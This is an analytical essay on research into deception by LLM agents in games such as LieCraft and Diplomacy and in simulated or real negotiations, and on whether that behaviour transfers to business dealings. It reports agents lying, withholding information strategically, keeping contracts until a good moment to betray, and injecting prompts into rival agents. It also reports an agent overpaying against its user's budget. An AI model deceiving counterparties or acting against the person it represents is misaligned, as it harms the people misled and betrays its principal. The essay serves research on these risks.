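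Prompts can also encourage deception. Those in the repeated games of Shi and colleagues told agents to put their own payoff first. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gave agents in simulated sales a prompt that recommended aggressive opening offers and pressure tactics. Companies are likely to give their agents similar instructions, so a strategic prompt may make an experiment more realistic, but the result then reflects both the model and its instructions.

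### A simulation that never mentioned deception

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do without such encouragement. In its simulation, agents running on GPT-5.4 gathered resources for a settlement. Their goals came in the form of a story, they could write freely, and their prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Some groups had fully shared goals, some had competing goals and some had a mix of both.

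Agents with shared goals were deceptive in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competitors and 19.31% for agents in mixed groups. When Shi and colleagues counted opportunities to deceive instead of messages, the gap between shared-goal and competing agents rose from 0.65 to 2.22 standard deviations, because competitors withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. For example, if an agent with shared goals sent ten messages over ten rounds and a competitor sent four, the published rates would imply about 2.9 deceptive messages from the first and 0.9 from the second.

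Oddly, the agents with nothing to gain from misleading each other did so most. Some of these messages may have been mistakes. An agent that carelessly overstates how much food is left says something false but isn't trying to deceive anyone. Agents with shared goals had 4.23 impulsive rounds of deception for every premeditated one, which fits carelessness at least as well as scheming. Labels for deception can also be far too broad, as in the Werewolf games of Agarwal and colleagues, where villagers apparently counted their own hedging as deception.

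Fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down. Mistakes are a less convincing explanation for this increase. Scarcity may have given agents more reason to mislead, although longer conversations might also have led to more errors.

Competing agents showed the opposite pattern, with 4.01 premeditated rounds for every impulsive one. But across the groups, 61–93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message. Shi and colleagues call this strategic silence, which means planning to gain by withholding information rather than lying. For example, an agent might find a rich patch of land and plan not to mention it. Agents could stay silent here, but in the earlier repeated games every agent had to announce an action, so one that planned to defect had to admit it or lie.

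Silence is harder to judge than a false statement. If the other agents believe that nobody has found any land, the agent's silence sustains a false belief. But parties are often entitled to keep information private, as when the company doesn't tell the residents its points in a scored negotiation. Whether silence counts as deception also has a large effect on the results. If 93% of the competitors' premeditated rounds were silent, counting only rounds with a deceptive message would reduce the number of premeditated rounds per impulsive round from 4.01 to 0.28.

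The simulation shows that a model can produce misleading messages even when its prompt doesn't mention deception. It also suggests that games with compulsory promises misrepresent the risk, since real negotiators can usually stay silent. But the agents were in an invented world, where no person lost anything by being misled.

### The same game in ten settings

Olson and colleagues designed LieCraft to test whether the setting changes how models behave when the incentives stay the same. Before each mission, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and identifying defectors, while defectors earn points by sabotaging it and can win a bonus if they aren't caught.

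The original setting is a fantasy quest. Other versions keep the rules and scoring but change the story. In the insurance version, for example, defectors deny claims for profit, and in the policing version they abuse their authority for personal gain. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often five of them chose to cooperate, in percent.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | Hospital | Average of all ten settings |
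|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 90 | 99 | 86 | 97 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12 | 83 | 95 | 87 | 79 | 78 |
| Gemma3-27B | 85 | 15 | 100 | 12 | 36 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 13 | 23 | 22 | 29 | 20 |

Nine of the twelve models cooperated less in the fantasy quest than they did on average, as would be expected if they defected because they saw the quest as make-believe. The difference was very large for Qwen2.5. But Gemma3-27B usually cooperated in the quest and usually defected as a police officer, and Gemini defected most of the time in every setting. For some models, then, the cooperation rate in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another, even when the payoffs are the same.

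The realistic settings, such as a hospital, were still recognizably games, in which players chose a secret role, collected points and voted on accusations. Olson and colleagues conclude that "all tested models willingly adopt unethical roles", but defection was one of two legitimate choices in the game, and the researchers had tuned the points to make both attractive. GPT-4o classified most of the defectors' successful deception as steering the discussion or shifting blame, and little of it as other outright falsehoods.

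### Law, reputation and repeat business

A player who lies in a game usually loses nothing once it ends. A supplier who lies about a delivery date may have to pay damages and may lose the customer. If $g$ is the gain from a false promise, $q$ the chance of being caught, $d$ the damages and $f$ the value of the lost business, the promise pays only if

$$g > q(d + f)$$

Suppose the supplier gains $2,000 by lying and has a 30% chance of being caught, which would mean $4,000 in damages and $6,000 in lost orders. The expected loss is $3,000, so lying is a bad idea. If the customer was never going to return, there are no future orders to lose, so the expected loss is only $1,200 and lying pays. Games are therefore much more like one-off deals with hard-to-check claims than like long business relationships.

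Ordinary bargaining may also reward warmth. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from entrants in a competition. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmth was associated with better outcomes, and aggressive agents reached an impasse more often. But a warm negotiator isn't necessarily honest. In Diplomacy, players about to betray an ally wrote more positively than loyal players did. Unlike human negotiators, AI agents can also use prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the other agent's input, and Walsh reports that it could be highly effective.

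These deterrents may also work less well on an agent, because damages and lost orders fall on the company, while the agent's goal may be only to get the best price by the end of the conversation. Unless that goal also covers future deals, the agent may act as if every deal were a one-off. Reputation also supported cooperation less well than contracts or mediators did in the games of Tewolde and colleagues. Anthropic says that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people don't exist yet. Ordinary laws against fraud still apply to companies, but a victim may struggle to prove that anyone intended a falsehood an agent made up.

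### Honesty may not carry over either

It would also be wrong to trust a model in business because it was honest in a game. Claude always kept its word in one of Shi and colleagues' repeated games and broke it more often than not in another. Kramár and colleagues' learned deviator kept nearly all its contracts while it waited for a good moment to break one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused secret alliances largely because the researchers called them unfair, and real offers rarely come with that warning.

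A model that deceives others in a game has shown that it can deceive, but a model that stays honest may have the same ability without using it. The ability probably carries over to other settings more easily than the inclination does, because giving a plausible false assurance takes much the same skill in Diplomacy as in an email to a supplier.

### Agents that bargain for people

Studies of commercial bargaining are closer to practice, but they mostly measure bargaining skill. Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, ran 15,000 simulated sales with five models. In each sale, a buyer with a secret maximum price and a seller with a secret minimum bargained for up to ten rounds. Every pairing of models negotiated over the same 600 products.

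OpenAI's o3 did best. As the seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made concessions and closed 95.6% of the negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides. In those deals, it captured an average of 77.0% of the available gains. Gemini-2.5-Flash did worst as the buyer. It conceded quickly, captured 24.3% of the gains and closed the fewest deals.

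In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off. Sellers still accepted a loss 5.0% of the time when the buyer was o3 and 11.5% of the time when it was GPT-4.1, but no more than 0.4% of the time with any other buyer. These losses are real harm, but they aren't evidence of deception, because the sellers knew their own minimum prices and could make this mistake without believing anything false.

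Offers were also binding, which ruled out false promises of the kind seen in Diplomacy, because neither side could break a deal after the other had relied on it. A seller could still write "I can't go any lower" when it could, but the researchers measured prices and deals, not whether the messages were true. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) quotes the university as saying that the study offers "some of the clearest answers yet" about which AI system comes out ahead. But all five models date from 2025, and there was no third party who could join a coalition, compete for the sale or remember a lie.

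In consumer sales, an agent can also harm the person it represents. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable.

Project Deal involved many parties and real goods. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and several agents could bid for the same item. In parallel trial markets, Anthropic gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the markets, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People rated the fairness of deals almost identically whichever model represented them. If people can't tell that they got a worse price, they may not notice that another agent misled theirs.

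Project Deal provides little evidence about deliberate deception, because the parties were colleagues who later met to exchange the goods, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. There is some evidence of deception by agents outside games, including a British safety evaluation that Stokel-Walker describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, but that evaluation wasn't a negotiation. Anthropic acknowledges in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that very little is known about how agents behave in complex, real-world settings with many agents.

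### What a test of transfer would have to hold constant

A convincing test would take the same model from a game to a business negotiation and change one thing at a time. The instructions, payoffs, private information, number of parties, chance of being caught and freedom to stay silent would all stay the same.

| Setting | After a broken promise | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | No consequences | 40% |
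| Supply deal | No consequences | 35% |
| Supply deal | The same partners return and remember | 10% |

In this example, describing the talks as a supply deal makes little difference, but repeat business makes a large one. A company could then worry less about whether the model thinks it is playing a game and more about one-off deals. Reliably detecting a difference as small as 5 points would take roughly 1,500 promises in each setting, and more if promises from the same negotiation tend to be kept or broken together.

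The test would need at least three parties, so that agents could make conflicting promises or exclude someone. It would also have to record what each agent knew and planned, and count both false statements and missed chances to correct a false belief. People could negotiate under the same conditions for comparison. *PieArena* (2026) provides some initial data for such a comparison, from 167 human sessions at a business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

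Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) studied a market in which agents traded books on behalf of employees. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A similar experiment could keep the model fixed and vary the setting and the consequences.

A real loss is the hardest thing to reproduce. Researchers could let agents negotiate with participants' own money, but the participants would first have to agree that an agent might mislead them. Their agreement would give the agents some of the same permission to lie that makes deception in Diplomacy so hard to interpret.
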